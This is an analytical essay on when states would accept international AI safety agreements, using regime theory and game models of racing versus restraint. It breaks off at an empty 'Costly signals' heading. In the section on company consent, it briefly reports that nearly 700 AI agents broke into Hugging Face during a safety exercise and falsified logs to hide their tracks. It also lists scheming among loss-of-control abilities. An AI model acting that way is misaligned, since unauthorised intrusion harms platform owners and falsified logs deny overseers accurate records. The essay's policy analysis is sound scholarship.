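# Preconditions for effective international AI safety agreements: interdependence, shared understanding and trust

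## International regimes and what an AI safety agreement would restrain

In an international AI safety agreement, states promise one another to report, test, limit or give up certain work on advanced artificial intelligence, because the harm it could do would cross borders. Proposals range from a hotline for accidents to a worldwide ban on building more capable systems. Whether any of them could work depends partly on when states will restrain themselves by agreement without a higher authority to enforce it. This question is much older than AI, and regime theory is the branch of international relations that studies it.

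### Cooperation under anarchy

Scholars of international relations call the absence of any authority above states "anarchy", by which they do not mean chaos. A government cheated by another has no police to enforce a judgment in its favor, as a shopkeeper cheated by a supplier does. *After Hegemony* (Keohane 1984), a study of how governments coordinate their economic policies, describes states as "subject to no superior government" and therefore reliant on self-help.

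Keohane distinguishes harmony, discord and cooperation. In harmony, each party pursues its own interest without considering the others and still helps them, as buyers and sellers do in the textbook version of a competitive market. In discord, governments regard each other's policies as obstacles and make no attempt to adjust them. For example, one government may protect an influential domestic industry in a way that hurts foreign producers. If the two governments then negotiate lower trade barriers, so that each comes to see the other's actual policy as helping its own aims, they are cooperating.

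On this definition, cooperation always starts from real or potential conflict, and threats can play as large a part in it as promises. The rivalry between the United States and China therefore does not by itself prove that they cannot agree on AI, though this is a common argument. Two states in perfect harmony would have nothing to negotiate. Agreement depends on whether rivals also share some interest that they can achieve only by adjusting to each other.

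*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gives the standard definition of an international regime: the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which states' expectations converge in a given area. A single bargain does not by itself make a regime. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct. Norms are general rights and obligations, rules are specific instructions, and procedures are how members make and carry out joint decisions. Keohane's account of money after the Second World War illustrates these parts. Governments held that open trade and payments were good (a principle) and that no state should manipulate its exchange rate for national advantage (a norm). Between 1958 and 1971 they put the norm into practice through pegged exchange rates, with procedures for consultation when a rate had to change. Governments later let their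 currencies float but still subscribed to the norm.

The protection of diplomats is a more familiar regime, and Krasner uses it to show how much cheating a regime can survive. Spies pose as diplomats and governments bug embassies, but they do so secretly, which suggests that they still accept the norm they are breaking. Iran openly rejected the norm when groups acting with the Iranian government's approval seized American diplomats. Secretly violating an AI agreement would differ from publicly repudiating it in the same way.

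Not everyone accepts that regimes have any effect. Susan Strange, whose objection Krasner reports, argued that regimes collapse as soon as bargaining power or perceived national interest shifts, so talk of regimes only hides the underlying interests. Krasner grants that military security has produced few regimes, because one side's gain there is often close to being the other's loss. AI raises both difficulties, since governments treat it as a source of military and economic advantage and the balance between them can shift within months.

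### What "effective" means

Signing an agreement is easy to observe, and compliance (conduct that matches the rule) often is too, but neither shows that the agreement achieved anything. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, calls a rule effective if it leads to a desired change in behaviour, compared with what people would have done without it. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch anyway, so the quotas changed almost nothing even though compliance looked nearly perfect. Later evidence suggests that the Soviet Union falsified its figures.

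Conversely, a rule that most people break can still restrain some of them. Most American drivers exceed the speed limit, yet when Montana replaced its daytime limit with a standard of "reasonableness", the share of drivers going faster than 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent within months. Raustiala also warns against crediting a treaty for compliance that is coincidental. After the Soviet economy collapsed, the successor states met many of their environmental commitments simply because their factories had stopped. Similarly, an AI developer might stay under a limit only because it had run out of money or electricity.

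Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, add that governments choose which treaties to make, so high compliance may only mean that the treaties ask for little, just as a school orchestra may make few mistakes because it picked easy pieces. They therefore measure the "depth" of an agreement by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that deeper agreements give states more to gain from cheating and so need stronger enforcement. The AI agreements worth having are those that at least one party would be tempted to break, and the good record of shallow treaties is weak evidence that states would comply with them.

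### Training, computing power and loss of control

Training produces an AI model by automatically adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on its data and tasks. Engineers do not write the model's behaviour by hand, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) stress in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can be certain how a model would act in situations unlike its training.

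Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation that chips carry out, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the total compute used in training is a key determinant of a large model's abilities, although better data and algorithms also improve them.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human intentions and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) repeats a list from the International AI Safety Report of abilities that experts associate with loss of control, including offensive hacking, persuasion, self-replication and scheming (pursuing hidden aims).

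### From incident reports to a ban on training

Proposals for AI agreements differ in what they would create and what they would forbid. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts them by function into seven models, including scientific consensus-building, emergency response and the enforcement of restrictions. Ordering the proposals by how much a party would have to change its conduct is more useful for understanding when states restrain themselves.

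**Incident notification** is the least restrictive kind of agreement. Each government agrees to tell the other when an AI system causes, or threatens to cause, serious harm across the border. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for this purpose. (The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, which here is only the administration's name for AI and does not mean systems beyond human ability.) In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says a likely trigger is an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. A warning could help the other government tell an accident from an attack. Both governments could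 still build and use whatever AI systems they liked, and would give up only the option of keeping such incidents from each other.

**Common testing** means that governments share or agree on methods for checking what a model can do before its developer releases it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected to exchange such practices with China, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Joint research on safety techniques and on preventing misuse belongs at about the same level; *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists both as ways states could cooperate. How much restraint testing involves depends on what follows a bad result. Exchanging methods obliges nobody to act on such a result, whereas a ban on releasing models that fail would be quite restrictive.

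**Limits on uses** forbid certain acts with systems that the parties may still build. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and, by Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough. Even under a precisely worded limit, a government keeps the capability and could drop the restraint during a crisis.

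**Limits on training** go furthest because they prevent the capability from being developed. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and regard AI far beyond human ability as an extinction risk, have drafted a full agreement. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing models.

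This is a deep agreement in Downs and colleagues' sense. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the prohibited amount of compute, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times, so their ceiling is below what developers had already used by 2025. They concede that the agreement would mean giving up useful capabilities and the American lead, and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, likewise told The Straits Times that he considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

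There are two reasons to restrict training, even though the harm comes from use. First, training at the frontier (the most capable level of the day) takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors have some hope of finding. Second, once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch every small cluster of chips able to run it. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that it would cost far less never to train the model.

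A limit on compute would still leave gaps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that substantial danger will probably come from further training after the main run or from inference (running the finished model), and that better algorithms will let developers reach dangerous abilities with less compute. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose a ban on research that would advance AI towards superhuman ability or undermine the checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors might police such a ban, but leaves open which research it should cover. That gap is serious because ideas are much harder to detect than data centres.

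### Whose consent matters

The United States and China matter most to an agreement. Chatham House judges them far ahead of the rest of the world in AI development and reports that together they outspend it. Chinese AI investment was on course for $98 billion in 2025, and private investment in the United States had reached $110 billion. A pause by either country alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months; if both countries paused and nobody else did, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses. Other states also matter because some could host that next developer and because the supply chain for AI chips runs through several countries. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all of them to follow if Washington and Beijing lead, though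 this forecast is untested.

A handful of companies matter as well, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Governments negotiate treaties and then turn them into domestic law, a step that Raustiala calls implementation, but the companies do the training, so an agreement would mostly have to change their conduct. They also know first when something goes wrong. In 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their tracks by falsifying logs. A government can warn another about such an event only after the company has reported it. Triolo therefore told VOA that both governments would need domestic reporting systems before their channel could work. For a much stricter agreement, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* names OpenAI and Anthropic as organisations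 that would have to stop frontier research, though they could still sell access to existing models.

Companies can also restrain one another without a treaty. Keohane describes how a few oil firms agreed in 1928 on where to produce and how to market their oil, and how practices against price-cutting outlasted the Second World War. The arrangement fell apart in the 1960s, when producing governments grew more assertive and independent firms entered the market. This precedent is only partly encouraging for AI, because the oil companies were protecting their profits, whereas a developer that delays a model for safety usually gives up some profit. Newcomers also threaten both kinds of restraint.

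### Three conditions for agreement

Interdependence means that each side's actions harm or benefit the other in ways that neither can escape alone. Shared understanding means that the parties agree on what the danger is, what causes it and what conduct would count as restraint. Trust means that each side believes the other prefers mutual restraint to exploiting it. These three headings condense longer lists by several authors, since regime theory has no canonical list. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), for example, includes shared gains, shared losses and trust among developers in its list.

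## What regime theorists say agreements need

Regime theorists disagree about what brings states to an agreement. *Integrating theories of international regimes* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 2000) describes three schools. Neoliberals explain regimes by the interests that states share, realists by the distribution of power among states, and cognitivists by what governments know and believe about the problem. Each school has considerable supporting evidence, but none has enough to prevail over the others. Krasner lists five causes of regimes, adding norms and custom to self-interest, power and knowledge.

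When regime theorists call something a condition for agreement, they may mean that states cannot agree without it, only that it makes agreement easier, or that it results from the agreement itself. Which meaning applies to trust affects what governments should do. They should work on trust first if they need it before they can sign anything, but if trust comes from keeping agreements, waiting for it would delay the agreements that could create it.

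### Sensitivity and vulnerability

The usual analysis of interdependence comes from Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977). They reserve the term for ties whose effects are costly to both sides, so two countries can have plenty of contact without being interdependent. They also distinguish sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how quickly and heavily a change abroad costs a country while its own policies stay the same. Vulnerability is the cost that remains after its government has had time to adjust. Suppose two countries import the same share of their oil and the price doubles. Both are sensitive to the increase, but if the first can open its own wells at moderate expense and the second cannot, only the second is very vulnerable.

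Vulnerability matters more than sensitivity for agreements, because a government that can protect itself alone does not need other governments to agree. For example, a country is sensitive but not very vulnerable to a rival's AI accidents if better computer security would stop the rival's AI agents from breaking into its networks. An AI system that nobody could contain would make every country vulnerable, however much each spent on its own defences.

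Keohane and Nye were as interested in power as in cooperation. Interdependence gives governments a reason to care about each other's conduct, but dependence is rarely equal, and the less dependent side can gain leverage by threatening to cut ties.

### Why selfish governments would want a regime

Two governments can depend on each other and still want opposite things. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, therefore makes common interest a separate condition, arguing that a regime can form only if some agreement would benefit every essential member. He takes the wish for agreements as given, since it depends on leaders' perceptions, domestic politics and ideology. He asks why governments would build a lasting framework of rules instead of settling each matter as it came up.

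Keohane's answer starts from a result by the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose smoke from a factory dirties a nearby laundry's washing. Coase showed that the two owners can bargain their way to an efficient outcome without a regulator, provided that the law makes clear who is liable, both have perfect information and bargaining costs nothing. Keohane argues that if these conditions held between states, they could strike every worthwhile deal on the spot and would have no use for regimes. In world politics, none of the conditions ever holds. No world government settles who is liable, information is expensive and often unobtainable, and negotiating takes time and money. Governments therefore miss deals that would benefit all of them. Even without goodwill or a world government, it is rational for them to pay for rules and procedures that make such deals possible, as long as the framework saves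 more than it costs.

Bad information can block a deal in several ways. A buyer who cannot tell a sound used car from a bad one may refuse to buy even from an honest seller, though both would gain from the sale. A government faces much the same problem when its rival knows far more about the AI models under discussion. Agreements can also make people careless, as insurance sometimes does, and some governments will sign in bad faith or promise more than they can deliver. Eagerness to join is not always a good sign. Keohane expects weak states to be keener on sharing research than strong ones because they have much to gain and little to give, but the scheme fails without the strong states.

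A regime's rules define what counts as cheating, and its procedures help members see how the others behave. Because a regime usually links many issues over many years, members can respond to a breach in one area by withholding cooperation in another. Hasenclever and colleagues add that a government known for breaking its word will have trouble finding partners later, and that members hesitate to wreck an institution that was hard to build.

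A regime can work with little trust at the start, because a government only has to expect that cheating would be discovered and would leave the cheater worse off. The argument is incomplete when the gains from cheating are large, because members then need some way to punish it. Keohane concedes that regimes have no means of punishment of their own and must rely on the power of their members.

He also argues that governments need to "know their partners, not merely know about them", because they have to judge how strongly the others want the agreement and whether they would keep it in bad times. He infers that secretive governments will find it harder to take part in regimes than open, apparently disorganised ones. Cooperation may also decline, he infers, when an issue becomes prominent in domestic politics, whatever the leaders intend. In the trade and monetary regimes after the Second World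 War, officials of different governments became friends and sometimes saw one another's confidential papers. However, the leading members of those regimes were mostly allies. Military rivals that keep their AI work secret would probably learn much less from each other through similar institutions.

Interdependence also affects how much effort bargaining takes. A government may be able to cut industrial tariffs safely only if others cut agricultural ones. When many issues are linked like this, which Keohane calls "issue density", a common framework saves effort, so he expects demand for regimes to increase. He adds in a footnote that linked issues can also make a regime harder to put together, as happened in the Law of the Sea negotiations of the 1970s, so more interdependence need not lead to more regimes.

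Founding a regime is also harder than keeping one. Keohane borrows a model from the economist Oliver Williamson in which a small group of firms settles at either a high or a low level of cooperation. Conditions must improve a great deal before the group moves from low to high, but it can then stay at the high level under much worse conditions. Keohane made the same claim about states in 1984. If this is right, a regime's survival among distrustful members is only weak evidence that the same states could have founded it.

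### Why security is harder than trade

Keohane took most of his examples from economics. In 1982 Robert Jervis, an American specialist in international security, asked whether military rivals could also form regimes. *Regional Security Regime, Confidence and Security Building Measures* (Emamjomehzadeh and Jahanshahrad, 2003) summarises his definition of a security regime as principles, rules and norms that allow states to restrain themselves because they believe others will do the same. The definition also requires states to do more than follow their short-run self-interest.

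Jervis gave three reasons why such regimes are harder to establish than economic ones:

- Security is often competitive by nature. Measures that make one state safer tend to make others less safe, an effect that Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, had analysed with game theory.
- The problems are unforgiving. A government that misjudges a tariff deal loses money and can renegotiate, whereas one that misjudges a rival's army may lose its independence.
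- Governments have difficulty telling how much security they have or need. They can count their exports, but they have no such measure of safety.

He added that the degree of conflict between the parties matters more than whether an issue concerns security or economics. An AI hotline and a ceiling on training both concern security, but the hotline should be much easier to agree on because much less is at stake.

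Jervis named four conditions that he considered necessary for a regime. The great powers must want it, meaning that they must prefer a regulated world to one in which every state acts alone, and must be able to accept something like the status quo. Each must also believe that the others value mutual security as it does, so a false belief that a rival is aggressive prevents a regime just as real aggression does. No major power may believe that expansion is the best way to protect itself, because a state that expands out of fear threatens its neighbours as much as one that expands out of greed. Finally, governments must see both war and pursuing security alone as damaging or expensive, since otherwise they have little reason to accept limits.

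Jervis's condition about expansion has a fairly close parallel in AI. A government with no wish to dominate anyone may still think it can be safe only if it builds the most capable systems before its rival does. If either Washington or Beijing firmly believed this, it would see a limit on training as a limit on its own protection. This extends Jervis's reasoning, which was about territory and arms.

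Jervis thinks countries need some trust before they can form a regime, while Keohane hopes the regime will make up for a lack of trust. Much of this disagreement comes from how much harm a betrayal would do. A country cheated by a trading partner can retaliate and recover, so it can learn from experience whether the partner is reliable, but a country that expects one betrayal to be fatal can't take that risk. Better information helps in both cases, but inspectors can observe what a rival is doing far more easily than what it wants.

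Jervis also warned that a shared wish to avoid disaster is not enough if one side's restraint alone can avert it. During the Cold War, both superpowers wanted to prevent all-out war, but either could have done so by giving way. Each therefore had a reason to press on and let the other back down.

Whether this applies to AI depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes mainly from two countries rushing, one could reduce it by slowing down, and the other could take advantage of that. If any sufficiently capable system might escape human control, one country's restraint would not avert the disaster, and the country that kept going would endanger itself too. The second case would be a much better basis for an agreement, but only if both governments believed they were in it. A government that considers its own engineers careful and its rival's reckless would still face Jervis's problem.

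His conditions do not require friendship. Emamjomehzadeh and Jahanshahrad describe how the enemies Israel and Syria reached an understanding over Lebanon in 1976 through American mediators. Syria could send in troops to stop the civil war, but it accepted limits on their number and how far south they went, and kept surface-to-air missiles out. The arrangement collapsed in the 1982 war, and a modified version returned after Israel withdrew in 1985. Each side had to believe only that the other wanted to avoid a direct clash in Lebanon.

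This restraint was much more limited than the kind Jervis had in mind. He declined to call American-Soviet relations a regime because their rules only reflected the two states' power and interests. His one clear example of a regime was the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers moderated their rivalry after defeating Napoleon.

### How experts can change what governments want

Keohane takes interests as given, and Jervis asks what governments must believe but does not explain how they come to believe it. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection on expert networks, Haas (1992) tries to explain where these interests and beliefs come from. He observes that officials facing a technical problem often do not know which policy would serve their country, so they turn to specialists. If specialists in several capitals share the same view of causes and effects, their governments may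 come to see their interests in similar ways and adopt similar policies, even though the balance of power has not changed.

Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a practical policy aim. A shared scientific method is not enough, because people who use the same method can still interpret ambiguous data differently. The experts explain to governments how a physical or social process works and what would probably follow from an action, which is different from providing intelligence about a rival's intentions.

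The ozone layer is one of the cases in the collection. A government that knows chlorofluorocarbons only as useful refrigerants has an interest in selling them. Once scientists persuade it that these gases thin the layer that blocks ultraviolet light, it also has an interest in stopping everyone's emissions, including its own. Its interests change because it has learned something about what it stands to lose, even though its industry and power are the same. Experts on loss of control could affect AI policy in the same way, though they would first have to agree on what evidence shows that a model is dangerous.

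Experts might not need to agree on everything. Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that American experts played a key role in spreading the idea of nuclear arms control, and that they were several factions united against common opponents.

Experts have limited influence, and they can agree on a mistake. Haas accepts that how far governments follow them still depends strongly on the distribution of power. He cites a study of British and American economists planning the post-war economy, whose agreement made a difference only on matters removed from political conflict. AI is a subject of open political conflict. Haas also refers to work on the "cult of the offensive" before the First World War, when Europe's military planners widely shared the mistaken belief that attacking first would bring victory, and this shared understanding made war more likely.

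Haas's contributors tried to isolate the influence of experts by comparing officials' beliefs over time and between countries with and without an active expert network. Such comparisons are better evidence than success stories, but the wider literature is less careful. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) found that the idea of epistemic communities had developed little and that most researchers had looked narrowly at groups of scientists, often in single cases. The research supports the claim that experts can change what governments want, but it is weak evidence of how often they do.

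### Relative gains

Joseph Grieco, a realist, objected in 1988 that neoliberals worry only about cheating. Even if both sides keep an agreement perfectly, one may gain more from it and later use the difference against the other. He expressed this as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, k is how much the state minds a gap between them, and U is what the agreement is worth to it overall. Suppose an agreement brings one country 3 and its partner 5. If k is 0.5, the agreement is worth 2 to the first country, which should accept it. If k is 2, the agreement is worth −1 and the country should refuse, although it would have been better off in absolute terms.

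Grieco expected k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, to be high when the partner is a long-standing adversary, when the issue concerns security, when the state's power has been declining and when gains in one field easily turn into strength in others. An AI agreement between the United States and China would meet most of these criteria. Its gains would also be hard to balance. A common ceiling on training would stop the leader and let the follower catch up, which Washington would count as a loss as long as it was ahead. Freezing both countries at their current levels would preserve the lead, and Beijing would object.

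One reply is that relative gains matter most between exactly two states. Duncan Snidal argued that with many states of similar size, a country that turns down every uneven deal falls behind the others, who keep making deals with each other. This does not help much with AI, where two countries are far ahead. Another reply is to compensate the side that gains less, and Grieco himself allows for cooperation on such terms. The best reply for AI is probably that an uneven agreement can still be better than none. If both governments expected a catastrophe without an agreement, even one with a high k might accept the smaller share. This reply depends on shared understanding, because it only works if both governments believe in the catastrophe.

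Even a common catastrophe may not remove the rivalry between states. Keohane distinguishes regimes that control what members do from those that insure them against bad luck, and notes that insurance makes little sense against a disaster that would hurt everyone equally. In a letter to him, Jervis pointed out that rivals may fear a disaster that hurts them unequally and leaves one much stronger. They could then agree in advance to preserve their relative positions. Keohane acknowledged the point but doubted that the state left stronger would honor the agreement.

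### Whether power explains everything

A more sweeping objection is that strong states create regimes and the other conditions matter little, because a dominant state gains so much from international order that it will provide it even if others contribute nothing. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger concluded that a stable world economy needs one state to stabilise it.

Keohane accepts that power shapes the choices governments have, so weak states may join a regime on poor terms because staying out would be worse. But he argues that power alone does not explain why regimes usually change some time after the balance of power does, why some last much longer than others in the same field, or why there were more of them in the late twentieth century than in the late nineteenth, when Britain supposedly dominated. He suggests that governments still want an institution that gives them good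 information, even after the state that set it up has weakened.

Keohane's main evidence that regimes can outlast a dominant power is that the post-war economic regimes did not collapse when American dominance declined in the 1970s. This is suggestive at best. Susan Strange, the British scholar whose scepticism about regimes Krasner reports, later disputed that American power had declined much. If she was right, the regimes' survival shows little about whether they can outlast a dominant power. Keohane himself considers the evidence inconclusive and says it is unknown how far institutions can make up for a missing leader. AI may be a hard test, since two leading powers would have to found an agreement together.

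### Strange's critique

Strange also objected to the whole approach, in an essay that Krasner (1982) printed in *International regimes* alongside his own closing one. She called the study of regimes a passing fashion, imprecise, biased towards order, too static and too focused on states. The charge of bias is that scholars who look for cooperation will find it in meetings and documents. Keohane quotes her observation that governments in the 1970s spoke mildly in trade organisations while acting harshly at home. He thinks this is somewhat exaggerated, but agrees that the amount of talking is a poor measure of communication. The number of AI summits is likewise a poor measure of communication between governments.

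The criticism that regime theorists have answered best is that they focus too much on states. According to Hasenclever and colleagues, regime theorists went on to study expert networks and the regimes that private companies maintain among themselves in insurance, banking and shipping. That makes the approach easier to apply to AI developers. The complaint that the approach is too static is harder to answer. Keohane's idea that regimes outlast the conditions that produced them explains why institutions persist, but persistence has drawbacks when the technology they govern changes every few months. An AI agreement could survive after its rules had stopped restraining anything important.

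### Necessary, helpful or produced by the regime

These theorists treat relatively few conditions as strictly necessary. Keohane requires a common interest and some obstacle that a regime could reduce, and Jervis requires all four of his conditions in security matters. Expert consensus, closely linked issues and open governments make agreement easier but are not required. Keohane considers a dominant state helpful at most, whereas Kindleberger considered it essential.

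A regime may itself produce better information, reputations and the expectation that others will reciprocate. Experts who gain posts in its institutions may then change what members want. Jervis requires trust in advance, while Keohane expects it to grow within a regime. The two views are compatible if governments begin with agreements under which a betrayal would do little harm, such as notifying each other of AI incidents, and take on riskier ones as they learn. Neither theorist has shown that low-risk agreements will lead to riskier ones.

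Theory helps to order the questions of whether both sides would gain from an agreement, whether they see the same danger, and what they would have to believe about each other before accepting limits. It cannot show that a condition holds between two particular governments. Keohane offered his claims as hypotheses that others would have to test. The table matches the conditions to interdependence, shared understanding and trust, but several fit these categories poorly, especially those concerning power and the division of gains.

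| Theorist | Condition | Role | Closest heading | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keohane and Nye | Each side's acts impose costs the other cannot cheaply escape | Helps | Interdependence | Good, though unequal dependence also gives one side leverage |
| Keohane | Every essential member would gain | Necessary | Interdependence | Partial: states can depend on each other and want opposite things |
| Keohane | Unclear liability, poor information or costly bargaining stands in the way | At least one necessary | None | Bad: these are obstacles that make a regime useful |
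| Keohane | Issues are closely linked | Helps | Interdependence | Partial: the links are between issues as well as states |
| Keohane | Governments are open to one another | Helps | Trust | Partial: openness gives grounds for trust or distrust |
| Keohane | Members expect others to reciprocate | Regime may produce it | Trust | Good |
| Jervis | The great powers want a regulated order | Necessary | None | Bad: this concerns power and satisfaction with the status quo |
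| Jervis | Each believes the others value mutual security | Necessary | Trust | Good |
| Jervis | No major power sees expansion as its best protection | Necessary | Shared understanding | Partial: this is a belief about strategy |
| Jervis | War and going it alone look costly | Necessary | Interdependence | Good |
| Haas | Experts agree on causes and evidence, and governments listen | Helps | Shared understanding | Good for the agreement, bad for the access, which depends on politics |
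| Grieco | Neither side gains too much more than the other | Necessary where k is high | None | Bad: full trust that the other will comply does not remove the problem |
| Kindleberger | One dominant state maintains order | Necessary | None | Bad: this concerns power alone |

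## Game models of restraint between rivals

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. The modeller lists what each party can do, assigns a payoff to every combination of choices, and works out what parties pursuing their own payoffs would do. The payoffs are assumptions, so such a model is mainly useful for identifying which facts and beliefs restraint would depend on.

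### A worked example

Two states each decide, at the same time and without a binding contract, whether to restrain their AI development or race. If both restrain, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend heavily and neither pulls ahead. A state that races alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Any racing, by one state or both, also creates a danger that costs each of them an expected loss L. (An expected loss is the harm multiplied by its probability, so a 10 per cent chance of losing 30 makes L equal to 3.)

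| | Other side restrains | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from restraining** | 3 | 0 − L |
| **Payoff from racing** | 5 − L | 1 − L |

If the rival races, racing is always better by 1, because the danger exists anyway. If the rival restrains, racing is better only if 5 − L is more than 3, so L must be less than 2.

If L is below 2, racing is therefore better whatever the other side does. Both states race and get 1 − L, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If L is above 2, each state does best by matching the other's choice. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau that Jervis retells. Hunters can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and one who runs after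 a rabbit leaves the others with nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but anyone who expects another hunter to leave will leave too.

In a stag hunt, a state has to judge how likely the other is to restrain. Call that probability p. Restraining brings 3p − (1 − p)L on average, and racing brings 4p + 1 − L. Restraint is at least as good when

p ≥ 1/(L − 1)

which is 2/3 at L = 2.5, 1/2 at L = 3 and only 1/5 at L = 6.

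L represents interdependence, p represents trust, and the two sides' estimates of L represent shared understanding. Interdependence can partly replace trust, since a state facing a very large L has reason to restrain itself even if it thinks its rival will probably race. Trust cannot replace interdependence in the same way, because when L is below 2, a state that is certain of its rival's restraint will exploit that restraint by racing.

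Disagreement about L alone can make an agreement fail. Suppose the true L is 3, and one state knows this but the other believes that L is 1. The second state expects 4 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint, so it races. If the first state expects this, it races too, and both end up with −2 when they could have had 3. To prevent this, the first state would have to change the second state's estimate of the danger. Proving its own good intentions would not help, because the second state never doubted them.

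Even two states with the same estimate of L can end up racing if they do not know that they agree. Suppose both put L at 2.5, but each sees a 40 per cent chance that the other puts it below 2. Then p is at most 0.6. Restraint requires p to be at least 2/3, so both race.

If two racers create much more danger than one, the example becomes a game of chicken, in which each side presses on in the hope that the other will give way. With a loss of 1 from a single racer and 3 from two, a state facing a racer gets −1 by holding back and −2 by racing, but it would still rather be the only racer. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game scenarios for testing AI safety, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, and brinkmanship to chicken.

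### The cost of being exploited

Jervis used these games in 1978 to ask what makes cooperation between states more likely. He thought the strongest obstacle was a state's fear that it would restrain itself while the other side did not, and suffer for it. In the example, a side that restrains alone gets a payoff of 0 before the loss L. With L = 3, it needs a trust of 1/2 to restrain. If restraining alone could cost a state its independence, lowering that payoff to −4, the trust it needs rises to 5/6. If the payoff is 0.5, the trust it needs falls to 1/3. Similarly, a hunter who will starve unless he eats today may chase the rabbit even though he likes venison and trusts his companions.

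A state that can survive being cheated can also wait to see what the other does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent, while Austria, with strong neighbours on its borders, could not. According to Jervis, American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb similarly thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought that a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

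He thinks conditions for cooperation are best when being cheated does little harm but a lasting breakdown does a lot. AI would meet these conditions if a country that fell behind could catch up within months, but not if the first lead were permanent.

Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compares the results if Britain builds, if Russia builds and if both build, and recommends that Britain build. As Jervis points out, it leaves out the case in which neither builds. Arguments about AI that compare only an American victory with a Chinese one also leave out the possibility of mutual restraint.

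### Playing more than once

States meet repeatedly, and this can produce restraint even without a shared danger. Set L to 0, so that a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that cheats gets 5 in each period until the other finds out and starts racing, and 1 in every period after that. Let d be the weight a state gives the next period relative to the present one, and let k (which here has nothing to do with Grieco's k) be the number of periods before punishment begins. Cheating is then worth an average of 5 − 4dᵏ per period and restraint is worth 3, so restraint holds if

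dᵏ ≥ 1/2

The discount factor d must be at least 0.5 if punishment begins after one period, and about 0.84 if it begins after four. Restraint therefore requires more patience when detection is slow, and a leader who expects to lose office soon may not be patient enough.

Repetition can also compensate for some disagreement about the danger. If racing brings the loss L in every period, the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ (2 − L)/4. The state that believed L was 1 would race in a single round, but in a repeated game with k = 4 it would show restraint if its d were at least 0.71. However, permanent racing remains an equilibrium, and patience alone does not move two states out of it.

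Around 1980 the American political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Experts submitted programs that played one another. Anatol Rapoport submitted the winner, a very simple program called "tit for tat", which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries, and tit for tat won again in a field of 62.

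These results support the idea that self-interested players can cooperate if they answer each move in kind, but two features of the tournaments limit what they imply for AI. First, the programs had accurate records of their opponents' moves, whereas a government may misread what a rival is doing in a data centre and start a round of retaliation without cause. Second, tit for tat never scores more than its opponent in a single match. It won on total points over many matches, which offers little reassurance to a government that cares mainly about staying ahead of one rival.

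### Costly signals

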